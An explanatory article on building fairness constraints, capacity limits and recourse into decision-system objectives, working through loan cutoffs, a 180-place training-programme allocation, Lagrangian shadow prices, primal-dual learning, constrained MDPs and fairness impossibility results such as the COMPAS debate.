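# Constraint-aware utility functions: building fairness, capacity limits and recourse into the objectives of decision systems

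## What a decision system optimises

A constraint-aware utility function is a numerical goal for a decision system that includes requirements it would otherwise omit, such as fair treatment of groups, a fixed number of places, or a way for rejected people to get a favourable decision later. A decision system is a rule, usually built on predictions, that decides which person gets which treatment. Banks use such rules to grant loans, hospitals to assign beds, welfare offices to choose whom to help, and online platforms to choose who sees which advertisement. Designers give the system an objective, which is the quantity it should make as large as possible. Economists call this quantity a utility function, and computer scientists call it a reward in problems where one decision leads to the next.

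Designers can build a requirement into a decision system as a constraint, which every permitted rule must meet however much this lowers the objective's value. They can instead subtract a penalty for each unit by which a rule misses the requirement, or include what they care about in the utility from the start. Researchers on algorithmic fairness have often chosen constraints. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018) complained in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* that this choice rested largely on intuition, without a rigorous argument that the constraint helps the group it should protect. Judging any such addition requires knowing what the system does without it.

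### One loan application

A bank deciding on loans predicts the probability p that each applicant will repay. Its objective is expected profit, which it maximises by choosing from a set of permitted rules. That set might include every possible way of turning an application form into a yes or a no, or only the ways that the law and the bank's own policies allow. *Fairness vs Performance* (Wilms and Heitz, 2026) defines a decision system as a rule of this kind, a mapping from what the institution observes about a person to what it does. Under this definition, two very different pieces of software that reach the same decisions are treated as the same system.

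Suppose the loan is for 1,000, the interest comes to 250, and a borrower who defaults repays nothing. Lending then brings the bank 250 × p − 1,000 × (1 − p) on average, and refusing brings it zero. The two are equal at p = 0.8, so the bank lends to everyone above 0.8. Scantamburlo, Baumann and Heitz (2023), in *On Prediction-Modelers and Decision-Makers*, give the general formula. If a repaid loan earns α, a default loses β, and the money would earn γ in some other use, the bank should lend when

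p > (β + γ) / (α + β).

If the bank could earn 25 elsewhere, the cutoff rises to 0.82. If it doubles the interest and has no other use for the money, the cutoff falls to 0.67 (ignoring that higher interest makes loans harder to repay). An applicant with p = 0.75 gets the loan only when the interest is doubled, even though the prediction is the same in every case.

The applicants here do not compete with each other. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), which uses a similar profit formula on a German credit dataset, explicitly states that a bank without a budget limit lends to everyone whose loan has positive expected profit. A hospital with twelve beds cannot admit everyone it expects to benefit if there are more than twelve such patients.

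### Prediction and decision

Scantamburlo and colleagues conclude from the loan case that "fair prediction" is a confused phrase. The modeller can check a prediction's accuracy against what later happened, but a decision has no such ground truth, and people judge it by its purpose and consequences. Only the decision has consequences, and moving the cutoff can make a fair system unfair without any change to the model. The distinction also matters for responsibility, since the people who build the model and those who act on it often work in different departments or companies, and the modellers may know little about the setting in which others will use their predictions.

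Better prediction does not remove the gap. *First-See-Then-Design* (Gupta, Kalampalikis and colleagues, 2026) points out that even with perfectly calibrated predictions (of the people given a 0.7, exactly 70% repay), the best decision still depends on what each outcome is worth. A healthcare simulation in *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) held predictive accuracy constant and changed only the rule for allocating scarce resources. Picking patients by how much each would gain per unit of resource produced 18–25% more realised utility than picking everyone above a risk threshold until the resources ran out. The first rule was bound to do better because it maximised what the simulation scored, so the size of the difference is more informative. The difference grew as resources became scarcer.

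The prediction must also be of the right quantity. In *Prediction Policy Problems*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015) contrast a policymaker deciding whether to pay for a rain dance with one deciding whether to carry an umbrella. The first needs to know whether dancing causes rain, while the second needs only the chance of rain, because umbrellas do not affect the weather. They apply the idea to hip and knee replacements under Medicare, the American public insurance for older people. Recovery takes months, so the operation is futile for a patient who dies soon afterwards. They predicted such deaths from earlier insurance claims and simulated giving the operations of the riskiest tenth of patients to eligible people of middling risk. Across Medicare, the swap would avert 10,512 futile operations a year and redirect $158 million. It would also postpone surgery for 38,533 people in the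 riskiest tenth who would not have died soon after surgery. Forecasts alone cannot determine whether that exchange is worth making, however accurate they are.

Acting on a forecast can also make it self-fulfilling. If doctors withhold treatment from patients because a model gives them a poor prognosis, those patients do badly and the model looks right. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* therefore argues that hospitals should monitor changes in treatment and in patients' outcomes before predictive performance.

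### Whose utility

The loan calculation counted only the bank's money. Liu and colleagues also count the effect on the borrower, and write both as functions of the repayment probability. The bank gains money if the borrower repays and loses money on a default, while the borrower's credit score rises after repayment and drops after a default. The loss from a default, relative to the gain from repayment, is different for the bank and the borrower, so the best cutoff for one can differ from the best cutoff for the other.

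Lending experiments by Gupta and colleagues illustrate how far a borrower's interests can differ from a bank's. The experiments score a borrower +10 for repaying a loan, −5 for defaulting, and −1 for being refused a loan they would have repaid. With those values, a loan benefits a borrower on average if their chance of repaying exceeds 5/16, or about 0.31. The bank in the example above sets its cutoff at 0.8, so it refuses applicants between 0.31 and 0.8 who would, on average, be better off with the loan. Gupta and colleagues say their values are illustrative, and different values would change the 0.31 threshold.

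Liu and colleagues prove that, under a mild assumption, a bank that maximises profit never lowers a group's average credit score, whereas a bank that must also lend to two groups at equal rates sometimes does. A cautious lender rarely makes loans that ruin people. But the proof assumes that a refusal does the applicant no harm, so it leaves out the main way a cautious lender harms people.

Choosing what to count is a moral choice, as *A Justice-Based Framework for the Analysis of Algorithmic Fairness-Utility Trade-Offs* (2022) argues, and it comes before any discussion of fairness. *Disaggregated Interventions to Reduce Inequality* (2021) takes up a further argument from Kasy and Abebe. If fairness means treating people of equal merit equally, and the institution's own objective defines merit, then a perfectly fair system can reinforce the inequality it started from.

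### 180 places and 1,000 applicants

Suppose a training programme has 180 places and 1,000 applicants, 500 in group A and 500 in group B. For each applicant, the programme has a probability that the person would benefit from a place. Its objective is the expected number of successes, meaning admitted applicants who benefit. *Fairness in Limited Resources Settings* (Bachmat and Livni Navon, 2026) studies the general form of this problem, in which an institution must allocate a fixed capacity between groups, knowing more about some than others.

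| Group | Chance of benefiting | Applicants | Expected to benefit | Places given | Expected successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 150 | 120 | 150 | 120 |
| A | 0.5 | 150 | 75 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 0.1 | 200 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.7 | 50 | 35 | 30 | 21 |
| B | 0.5 | 350 | 175 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.05 | 100 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Both | | 1,000 | 430 | 180 | 141 |

Each group contains 215 people who can be expected to benefit, but those in A are easier to identify. Most of them are among the 150 applicants with a score of 0.8, while most of those in B are among 350 people of whom the programme knows only that half would benefit.

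The last two columns give the solution. The programme ranks everyone by their chance of benefiting and admits applicants in that order until the places run out. No other selection does better, because whenever someone admitted has a lower chance than someone left out, swapping them raises the expected total. All 150 of A's strongest applicants therefore get in, and the remaining 30 places go to B's applicants at 0.7. Any 30 of those 50 applicants give the same expected total, so a lottery could choose among them. The programme expects 120 + 21 = 141 successes, compared with about 77 if all 180 places were filled at random.

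Bachmat and Livni Navon show that when a programme fills every place, every sensible weighting of wasted places against missed deserving applicants gives the same ranking. This is because the number of places is fixed, so each extra success means one fewer wasted place and one fewer deserving applicant missed.

The example makes prediction look more useful than it is in practice. It assumes that the probabilities are correct and that they describe what the programme would do for a person, which requires causal knowledge that is harder to obtain than a forecast. It also leaves out time. In *Waiting Buys Exactly Two Moments* (2026), a planner who waits for better information loses the people at highest risk first. Some researchers doubt that institutions should rank individuals at all. *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (2026) cites critics who argue that such systems often fail to meet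 their own goals. It also cites a model by Shirali and colleagues in which targeting individuals beats targeting whole units, such as schools or neighbourhoods, only when the budget is high and the units are not very unequal.

### What is wrong with 141, and for whom?

For the programme, if successes are all it wants, nothing is wrong. No selection of 180 people has a higher expected total.

The programme admits 30% of group A and 6% of group B. It admits about 56% of the people in A who would benefit (120 of 215) and about 10% of those in B (21 of 215). It turns away 289 people who would have benefited, and 194 of them are in B.

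The rule ignores group membership, as its defenders can fairly point out, and rejects an applicant at 0.5 in either A or B. But Bachmat and Livni Navon describe groups with patchier medical histories, and newly appointed researchers who compete for grants against colleagues with long records. In such cases, a middling score partly reflects how little the institution knows about the applicant. In their simulation, with places for 1% of the population, the group with the more spread-out predictions gets a large majority of the places. They add that institutions often dislike this result. For example, a city that runs a programme for gifted children does not want them all to come from one neighbourhood. If so, 141 was the wrong target by the programme's own standards, and the objective was a proxy, a measurable quantity optimised in place of the one that matters. The software cannot correct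 for this because, as *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) notes, a model cannot distinguish the proxy from the intended task.

Leaving something out of the objective can do a lot of harm. Russell (2014) writes in *Of myths and moonshine* that an optimiser whose objective covers only some of the variables "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a version of this for a world in which everything valuable draws on shared resources. If the optimisation converges, every attribute missing from the objective ends at its minimum, because the system could otherwise reduce it further and use the freed resources to increase something the objective includes.

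The result depends on its assumptions. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, a reply to Russell, notes that the claim is not obviously true when the optimised variables need only take ordinary values. The example of the 180 places partly supports this caution. B's selection rate falls only to 6%, because once A's 150 strongest applicants are selected, B's applicants at 0.7 outrank everyone left in A and take the last 30 places. The objective has no term for B's selection rate, so the ranking alone determines it, and 30 more applicants in A at 0.8 would have reduced it to zero.

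Requirements for fairness, capacity limits and recourse could each change what a decision system optimises. Fairness needs a definition before anyone can compute with it, such as equal selection rates for two groups, or equal selection rates among the members of each group who would benefit.

The problem already includes capacity, the largest number of people the system can select. Without this limit, a system maximising the plain objective would admit all 1,000 applicants, including the hundred with a one-in-twenty chance, because each adds something to the expected total.

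Recourse is a rejected person's ability to obtain a favourable decision through actions open to them. If the 350 applicants in B score 0.5 because the programme has little information about them, a reference or an entrance test might show which of them would benefit, provided the programme accepts such evidence and lets people apply again. A programme that does so and one that rejects people permanently can make the same first selection, and both would score 141.

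## Constraints, penalties and prices

Suppose the training programme's managers decide that 150 places for group A and 30 for group B is too lopsided. Let D be the difference between the two groups' places, which is 120 in the selection that yields 141 expected successes. Each group has 500 applicants, so a smaller D also means closer selection rates. Whether selection rates are the right thing to equalise is a separate question. The programme can write the requirement for a smaller D in several ways, and the choice affects who gets in.

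Under a hard constraint of D ≤ 40, the best permitted selection gives 110 places to A and 70 to B (110/70). All of A's places go to applicants with a 0.8 chance of benefiting, which yields 88 successes. B's places go to all 50 of its applicants with a 0.7 chance and 20 of those with a 0.5 chance, which yields 45. The total is 133, eight fewer than before.

With a penalty, the programme would instead subtract an amount m from its expected successes for each place of difference.

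Under a strict priority (lexicographic) ordering, the programme compares selections on D first and uses successes only to break ties. It then chooses 90/90, with 127 successes, and would give up any number of successes to reduce D by a single place. If it puts successes first, the split stays at 150/30, because no other split produces 141 successes.

A limit can also apply across many intakes. If D only has to be at most 40 on average, the programme can choose between 130/50 and 90/90 by tossing a coin each year. D then averages 40 and successes average 133, but half of the intakes exceed the limit by 40 places. If D has to be at most 40 with a probability of 95%, it can be any size in one intake out of twenty. The programme can return to 150/30 in that intake, and successes then average 133.4.

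### The Lagrangian and shadow prices

The Lagrangian is a formula that turns a limit into a price. If U(x) is the objective under a selection x, g(x) is the quantity to limit, and c is the limit, then

L(x, λ) = U(x) − λ × (g(x) − c).

The multiplier λ, which cannot be negative, is the amount subtracted from L for each unit above the limit and added for each unit below it. For any given λ, the maximum of L over all selections is at least the best result achievable within the limit, because nothing is subtracted for a selection that respects the limit. The dual problem is to find the λ that makes this maximum as small as possible. If the smallest maximum equals the best result achievable within the limit, strong duality holds. Otherwise, the difference between them is the duality gap.

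With a cap of 40 on D, the ceiling is 135 at λ = 0.1, 133 at λ = 0.15 and 135 at λ = 0.2. The lowest ceiling is therefore 133, which 110/70 achieves, so the gap is zero.

The best multiplier, 0.15, is also the shadow price of the cap, which is how much the best objective value would rise if the programme loosened the cap by one unit. Raising the cap by two lets the programme move one place from a B applicant with a 0.5 chance of success to an A applicant with a 0.8 chance. That adds 0.3 expected successes, or 0.15 per unit. For caps from 80 up to 120, the B applicant who loses the place has a 0.7 chance, so the shadow price is 0.05. From 120 upwards it is zero, because the programme would not use the extra room.

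The number of places also has a shadow price. Without a cap on D, one more place would go to a B applicant at 0.7 and add 0.7 successes. With the cap at 40, two extra places must go to one A applicant at 0.8 and one B applicant at 0.5, so each place adds 0.65 successes on average. The fairness limit therefore makes extra capacity slightly less valuable.

### Charging for the difference

The programme could instead set no limit and apply a penalty of m for each place of difference. Moving one place from A to B reduces D by two, which lowers the penalty by 2m. Each of the first 20 moves replaces an A applicant at 0.8 with a B applicant at 0.7 and loses 0.1 successes, so the programme makes these moves only if m exceeds 0.05. After that, B has only applicants at 0.5 left, so each move loses 0.3 successes and m must exceed 0.15. The table also shows the effect of the same penalties when the programme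 has only 100 places.

| Penalty m | Split of 180 places | Expected successes | Split of 100 places | Expected successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.05 | 150/30 | 141 | 100/0 | 80 |
| Between 0.05 and 0.15 | 130/50 | 139 | 50/50 | 75 |
| Above 0.15 | 90/90 | 127 | 50/50 | 75 |

The split of 110/70 does not appear. At exactly m = 0.15 it scores 133 − 0.15 × 40 = 127, but so does every other split from 130/50 to 90/90. When the penalty equals the shadow price, the right answer is therefore one of many splits tied for the best score, and at any other penalty a different split scores higher.

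A penalty of 0.1 leaves a difference of 80 when there are 180 places but removes the difference when there are 100, because B's 50 applicants at 0.7 can fill half of the smaller programme and full parity therefore sacrifices few successes. A budget cut that reduced the number of places from 180 to 100 would change the programme's fairness policy without anyone deciding to change it. A cap of 40 would still limit the difference to 40 in the smaller programme, giving 70 places to A and 30 to B, with 77 successes. But a difference of 40 is a larger imbalance among 100 places than among 180, so the programme might want to restate the cap as well.

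These difficulties come from penalising the whole difference. If the programme penalises only the places of difference beyond 40, any m above 0.15 gives exactly 110/70. That kind of penalty has the limit built in, so someone still has to choose the limit.

### When a weight can replace a limit

*Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) sets out when a fixed penalty weight and a constraint lead to the same choice. The main condition is convexity. For a system that maximises, this roughly means that any mix of two options is also an option, that returns diminish or stay level, and that a mix never breaks a limit by more than the average of the two options. Under these conditions, if suitable multipliers exist, the best constrained choice is also a best choice under a penalty with those multipliers as weights, and it is the only one if returns diminish strictly. In the training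 programme, returns fall in steps, with long level stretches where many applicants have the same score, so many splits tie at 0.15.

Without convexity, a penalty can fail to produce even a tie. Suppose any split strictly between 130/50 and 90/90 requires an extra mixed class, whose cost reduces the total by three successes. With a cap of 40, the programme still chooses 110/70, now with 130 successes, because 90/90 yields only 127. A penalty on D can no longer make it choose 110/70, because m would have to be below 0.075 to beat 90/90 and above 0.225 to beat 130/50. The lowest ceiling in the dual problem is still 133, so the duality gap is three successes.

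Ramirez and colleagues prove that the same failure occurs in a short textbook-style problem, minimising cos x while keeping sin x below a limit, for x between 0 and π/2. A weight below 1 leads to the solution that ignores the limit, while a weight above 1 drives sin x to zero and makes the objective much worse. They argue that training a neural network is rarely convex, so users of fixed weights cannot assume that a suitable weight exists.

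Even when a suitable penalty weight exists, finding it takes a lot of computation. In one experiment, researchers wanted a network with at least half of its parameters set to zero. A search over penalty weights took seven full training runs to come within one percentage point of that target, and they report that a constrained method can do this in one. They add that lowering a weight relaxes a requirement just as raising a limit does, but can be mistaken for routine tuning. They do not object to penalties for soft preferences, and concede that a model that meets a constraint on its training data may violate it on new data.

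### Learning the price

Nobody running a large system knows the shadow prices in advance. Primal-dual methods search for the decisions (the primal part) and the prices (the dual part) together. In the simplest version the system finds the best decisions at the current price, measures how far they miss the limit, and changes the price in proportion:

new λ = λ + step × (D − 40), or zero if that is negative.

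The price rises while the system violates the constraint and falls when there is room to spare. With a step of 0.001 and a starting price of zero, the training programme would go through these rounds:

| Round | Price λ | Best split | D | Change in price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 150/30 | 120 | +0.08 |
| 2 | 0.08 | 130/50 | 80 | +0.04 |
| 3 | 0.12 | 130/50 | 80 | +0.04 |
| 4 | 0.16 | 90/90 | 0 | −0.04 |
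| 5 | 0.12 | 130/50 | 80 | +0.04 |

From then on, the price alternates between 0.12 and 0.16, and the split alternates between 130/50 and 90/90. Over these later rounds, D averages 40 and successes average 133, which is the right answer. But a programme that stops at any one of these rounds has either broken the limit or given up six more successes than necessary. A smaller step would keep the price closer to 0.15, but the split would still jump.

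One remedy is the augmented Lagrangian, which adds a quadratic penalty. Suppose the programme also subtracts 0.0005 × (D − 40)² from its score. This penalty breaks the ties, so each price has one best split. With the same step as before, the programme chooses 135/45, then 130/50 twice, then 120/60 and finally 110/70, where it stays.

LinkedIn uses a smoothed search for prices in DuaLip, its software for very large matching problems. *DuaLip-GPU Technical Report* (Dexter, Rahmattalabi and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical case, in which the system assigns users to items such as advertising campaigns. It can assign a user fractions of several items, as long as they add up to at most one, and each item has a limit such as a budget. The objective and the limits are all linear, so this is a linear programme.

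DuaLip computes a price for each item's limit. With these prices, it can compute each user's assignment separately, so the processors need to share only the prices. The new version runs on GPUs and reaches a given accuracy at least ten times faster than the old version did on CPUs.

A linear programme can have the same ties as the training programme. DuaLip therefore adds a small quadratic term, which makes the best assignment unique and lets it shift gradually as prices change. The term also alters the problem slightly. *Large-Scale Regularized Matching on GPU Clusters* (2026) describes a way to limit this distortion by starting with a fairly large term and shrinking it as the search approaches a good solution.

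A fairness requirement adds two rows to the table of limits. LinkedIn's *A Matching Problem with Fairness Constraints*, a page of the software's documentation, gives an example with film recommendations for four users, two of each type. The first row requires the average number of recommendations per user of type 1, minus the average for type 2, to be at most δ. The second requires the same with the types reversed. Both rows are necessary because a single linear limit can stop only one group from getting ahead by more than δ. Each row has its own price, which the solver adjusts as it does the price of a film with limited availability. The training programme's cap of 40 places would correspond to δ = 0.08, since 40 is 8% of 500.

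Adding the rows takes little code, but they constrain only expected group averages, so one user can receive far fewer recommendations than another of the same type. They also count a useless recommendation the same as a good one. The page is a tutorial, so it is not evidence of how LinkedIn treats its members.

### Decisions in sequence

A lender or a welfare office rarely decides only once. Today's refusals affect who applies next month, and money spent in spring is gone by autumn. A Markov decision process models such a problem as a set of states, the actions available in each, and the probabilities of moving from one state to another. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of taking each action in each state. Eitan Altman's 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* is the classic treatment of the version with constraints, which asks for the policy π that

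maximises V₀(π) subject to V₁(π) ≥ c₁, ..., Vₙ(π) ≥ cₙ.

V₀ is the expected total of the main reward over time, and the other Vs are expected totals of other rewards, such as help given to a particular group. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The limits apply to expected totals, so they hold on average, as in the coin toss between 130/50 and 90/90.

The best policy under a constraint may have to be random. Szepesvári (2020), in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, gives an example with two states, left and right. Suppose an agent starts on the left three times out of four, and only its first step counts. Staying on the left earns nothing. Moving right earns +1 of the main reward and −1 of a second reward, which must average at least zero. An agent that starts on the right earns +1 of both. Always moving right from the left state breaks the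 constraint, while never doing so earns an average main reward of only 0.25. Moving right on a third of the starts from the left raises that average to 0.5 and meets the constraint exactly. Szepesvári admits that organisations find randomness hard to defend, since it raises questions of accountability when what a customer sees is chosen at random.

Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error on a reward. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proves that strong duality holds for constrained reinforcement learning problems even though they are not convex in the policy. The theorem requires bounded rewards and at least one policy that meets every limit with room to spare.

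The proof describes a policy by how often it takes each action in each state, with later actions counting for less. All the Vs are linear in these frequencies. For any two policies, a third has exactly the average of their frequencies, and therefore of their rewards. The best achievable reward, plotted against the limits, then has no dents like those the extra mixed class caused in the training programme.

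In practice the policy is usually a neural network that can only approximate the ideal one. Paternain and colleagues show that the resulting loss is at most proportional to the approximation error divided by 1 − γ, where γ is the discount factor. A discount factor of 0.99 multiplies the error by 100. They acknowledge that many networks in use are too restricted for this result to apply, because they output only the mean and perhaps the variance of an action. The theorem also does not always hold when the designer does not know the transition probabilities and plans for the worst case. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example with a duality gap above zero.

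Even a duality gap of zero guarantees only that the dual problem gives the right value. Szepesvári warns of a "scalarization fallacy", the belief that one can solve a constrained problem by finding the best multipliers, adding up the rewards with those weights, and solving the resulting unconstrained problem. An unconstrained problem always has a deterministic optimal policy, but in the two-state example no deterministic policy is optimal under the constraint. At the best multipliers, the right policy ties with wrong ones, just as 110/70 ties with other choices at 0.15.

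### Constrained learning in 2025 and 2026

Recent work has focused on getting a usable policy from primal-dual training. The older guarantees cover a mixture, in which the system stores every policy from training and picks one at random each time it runs. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* that any single policy in the mixture may break the limits badly. Practitioners therefore deploy the final policy, which can oscillate and is not covered by the guarantees. Lu and colleagues prove that, in the version of their method for small problems, the final policy is within ε of the best reward and of the limits after a number of training steps that grows as 1/ε⁶. A more practical version performed about as well as strong existing methods on simulated control tasks.

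Later in the year, *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), from the same group, reduced the bound to 1/ε³·⁵, apart from logarithmic factors, and dropped the assumption that the system may start in any state. Halving the permitted error multiplies the earlier bound by 64 and the new one by about 11. These are worst-case bounds, so they do not predict how long training takes on a real problem.

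How fast the price should move is less settled. In most theory, the multiplier is updated slowly so that the policy can adapt to an almost constant price. Szepesvári argued, from a simulation with one state and two actions, that a slow multiplier makes the policy swing between extremes and that the multiplier should move faster. Baelde (2026), in *Parametric Resonance in Primal-Dual Learning for Slowly Non-Stationary Constrained MDPs*, found that the default steps in three reference code libraries are 117 to 167 times as large for the multiplier as for the policy. A practical reason to use a fast multiplier is that a slow one leaves a constraint violated for a long time.

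Baelde's application is automated bidding for advertising space, where the multiplier is the shadow price of the advertiser's budget and conditions change between night and the evening peak. A fast multiplier can overshoot repeatedly when the policy learns from a lagging estimate of spending while the multiplier responds to actual spending. Using the same estimate for both removes this instability, but the system then misses its limit by the estimate's error. This is consistent with Szepesvári's result, because Szepesvári assumed stable conditions and steps that shrink over time, while Baelde studied changing conditions and fixed steps.

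Engineers also borrow from industrial control, using controllers that respond to a violation's size and rate of change as well as its accumulated total. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers these controllers and describes the multiplier as a "learned price of constraint violation". *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still lists oscillation near the limit as a common problem, and includes such controllers, quadratic penalties and smoothing among the existing remedies.

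### Can a single reward express a constraint?

All these methods keep the constraint separate from the reward. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, proposed the reward hypothesis, which holds that any goal amounts to maximising the expected total of a single number received over time. If that is right, a designer who wants a limit on D never needs a separate constraint and only has to find the right reward.

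In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) identify exactly what the hypothesis assumes. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between possible histories, including lotteries over histories, and prove that a reward of the usual kind exists if and only if the preferences satisfy five axioms. The first two require that the preferences compare any two options and contain no cycles. The fifth governs how preferences between two histories carry over when the same event is added to the start of both. Constraints can make preferences violate the other two axioms, independence and continuity.

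Independence requires that someone who prefers X to Y also prefers a coin toss between X and Z to one between Y and Z. Bowling and colleagues give a small abstract counterexample, and the training programme provides another. If the limit is an average D of at most 40, the programme prefers 110/70 to 130/50, because 130/50 breaks the limit. A coin toss between 110/70 and 90/90 averages a D of 20 and 130 successes, while one between 130/50 and 90/90 averages a D of 40 and 133 successes. Both coin tosses are within the limit, so the programme prefers the second, reversing its earlier preference and violating independence.

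The programme's preferences violate continuity. It prefers 110/70 to 90/90, and 90/90 to 130/50, so continuity requires some lottery between 110/70 and 130/50 to be exactly as good as 90/90. But any chance of 130/50, however small, pushes the average D above 40 and makes the lottery unacceptable, and with no chance of it the programme gets 110/70, which it prefers to 90/90.

Bowling and colleagues conclude that constrained problems do not always fit their notion of a goal, but this does not show that constrained goals are irrational. The reversal in preferences makes sense for a limit on an average, which works like a budget, because whether a household can afford one purchase depends on what else it buys. A strict priority ordering keeps independence and gives up only continuity, so someone who accepts such priorities can reject the continuity axiom instead of the goal. *Three Dogmas of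 Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes a related point, that accepting the reward hypothesis means accepting only goals whose parts can all be compared and measured on one scale.

Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that, in problems with several rewards, a single reward can reproduce a ranking of policies only if the ranking comes from adding up the separate rewards with fixed weights. Except in trivial cases, a single reward therefore cannot express strict priorities among the rewards or the rule "reach this threshold on the first reward, then maximise the second".

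Their result depends on what it means to express a task. They note that if a reward only has to make one chosen policy optimal, a suitable reward exists for any policy that does not randomise or depend on the past. They require the reward to rank imperfect policies correctly too, because training seldom finds the best one. Even under the weaker standard, a reward cannot express every constraint, since Szepesvári's example needs a random policy and no fixed reward can make a random policy the only best one.

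Szepesvári concludes that the hypothesis is too limiting for problems with constraints, but keeps many of the methods built on it. At any moment, a primal-dual system is maximising a single weighted reward, which existing methods can do. The second process handles the constraint by changing the weights whenever the system misses its limit.

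## Fairness as a constraint or as part of the utility

The cap on D compared the two groups by their number of places. Researchers have defined fairness between groups by many other rates, but most of the debate concerns four criteria. In the formulas below, P is a share of people and the vertical bar means "among".

Demographic parity means equal selection rates:

P(admitted | A) = P(admitted | B).

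When the training programme simply maximises successes, it admits 30% of group A and 6% of group B.

Equal opportunity means equal selection rates among people who would benefit:

P(admitted | would benefit, A) = P(admitted | would benefit, B).

Here the programme's rates are 56% and 10%. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) proposed this criterion as a replacement for demographic parity.

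Equal false-positive rates means equal selection rates among people who would not benefit:

P(admitted | would not benefit, A) = P(admitted | would not benefit, B).

The programme admits 30 of the 285 such people in group A (11%) and 9 of the 285 in group B (3%). Equal false-positive rates matter most where selection is a burden, such as jail before trial or an investigation by Amsterdam's welfare office. Hardt and colleagues call the combination of equal opportunity and equal false-positive rates "equalised odds".

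Calibration applies to scores instead of selections. Among people with a score of s, the share who would benefit is s in both groups:

P(would benefit | score s, A) = P(would benefit | score s, B) = s.

The example assumes that the programme's scores are calibrated. Calibration does not guarantee predictive parity, which means that admitted people benefit at the same rate in both groups. In the example, 80% of those admitted from A and 70% of those admitted from B would benefit.

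Hardt and colleagues object that an institution can satisfy demographic parity by choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in the other. They add that it rules out even a perfect predictor if a larger share of one group qualifies. Equal opportunity always permits a perfect predictor, and they argue that it also gives institutions a reason to collect better data. The example partly supports that argument. If an entrance test identified ten of B's 350 applicants at 0.5 as certain to benefit, the programme's total would rise by 3 without any constraint and by about 5 under equal opportunity. If the test showed whether each of the 350 would benefit, however, the gains would be almost the same, at 38 without a constraint and 37 under equal opportunity.

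Calibrated risk scores can conceal deliberate discrimination. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017) gives the hypothetical example of an official who wants to release all white defendants. In both races, 20% of defendants reoffend. The official uses criminal records to sort black defendants into groups with risks of 10%, 20% and 40%, but ignores the records of white defendants and scores them all at 20%. If the official jails everyone who scores above 30%, only black defendants are jailed, even though the scores are calibrated for both races.

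### Criteria that cannot hold together

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, consider three conditions on a score:

- The score is calibrated within each group.
- People who would benefit have the same average score in both groups.
- People who would not benefit have the same average score in both groups.

A score can meet all three conditions only if the available information predicts every outcome perfectly or the groups have equal base rates, meaning that the same share of each group would benefit. This theorem applies to human judgements as well as software. A similar limit holds for approximate versions, since a score can nearly meet all three conditions only if prediction is nearly perfect or base rates are nearly equal.

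The training programme falls under the second exception, because both base rates are 43%. Its scores still do not meet all three conditions, because the average score among people who would benefit is 0.63 in A and 0.52 in B. Two remedies are possible, and both discard information. The simplest is to give all 1,000 applicants a score of 0.43, but the programme then could not use the scores to choose between them. A less drastic one is to give about 95 of A's strongest applicants and 95 of its weakest the same score of 0.45.

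Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, proves a related result for yes-or-no classifications. Call people positive if they have the outcome the classifier looks for, such as benefiting from a place or reoffending. Let r be a group's base rate, PPV the share of selected people who are positive, FPR the false-positive rate, and FNR the share of positive people whom the classifier fails to select. Then

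FPR = r / (1 − r) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR).

If two groups have the same PPV but different base rates, they cannot also have both the same FPR and the same FNR, except in extreme cases, such as when the classifier never selects anyone wrongly.

Chouldechova applied this to COMPAS, a score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica had found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been labelled high-risk. The developer, Northpointe, replied that COMPAS satisfies predictive parity. Both claims were accurate. In data from Broward County, Florida, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. If PPV were 0.6 and FNR 0.4 for both races, the formula would give false-positive rates of 42% and 26%. No adjustment to the cutoffs could have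 satisfied both sides, so the courts would have had to decide which error rate mattered more.

### A separate threshold for each group

Each fairness constraint permits many selections. Under demographic parity, the programme must give 90 places to each group, and it gets the most successes by filling them from the top of each group's ranking. All of A's places go to applicants at 0.8. In B, the 50 applicants at 0.7 and 40 of those at 0.5 get in. The total is 72 + 55 = 127 successes. The cutoff is 0.8 in A and 0.5 in B, with a lottery among applicants who tie at the cutoff.

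The same reasoning applies to error rates. Each group has 285 people who would not benefit, so equal false-positive rates mean an equal number of wasted places in each. Applicants with a 0.8 chance of benefiting produce four expected successes per wasted place, compared with one for applicants at 0.5, so the programme should again admit those most likely to benefit first. The best split is about 114/66, with 134 successes.

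Equal opportunity requires the same number of successes in each group, since 215 people in each would benefit. If A gets x places, it has 0.8x successes and B has 35 + 0.5 × (130 − x). These are equal at x = 76.9, so the split is about 77/103, with 123 successes in total. B now gets more places than A because it needs more of them to reach the same number of successes.

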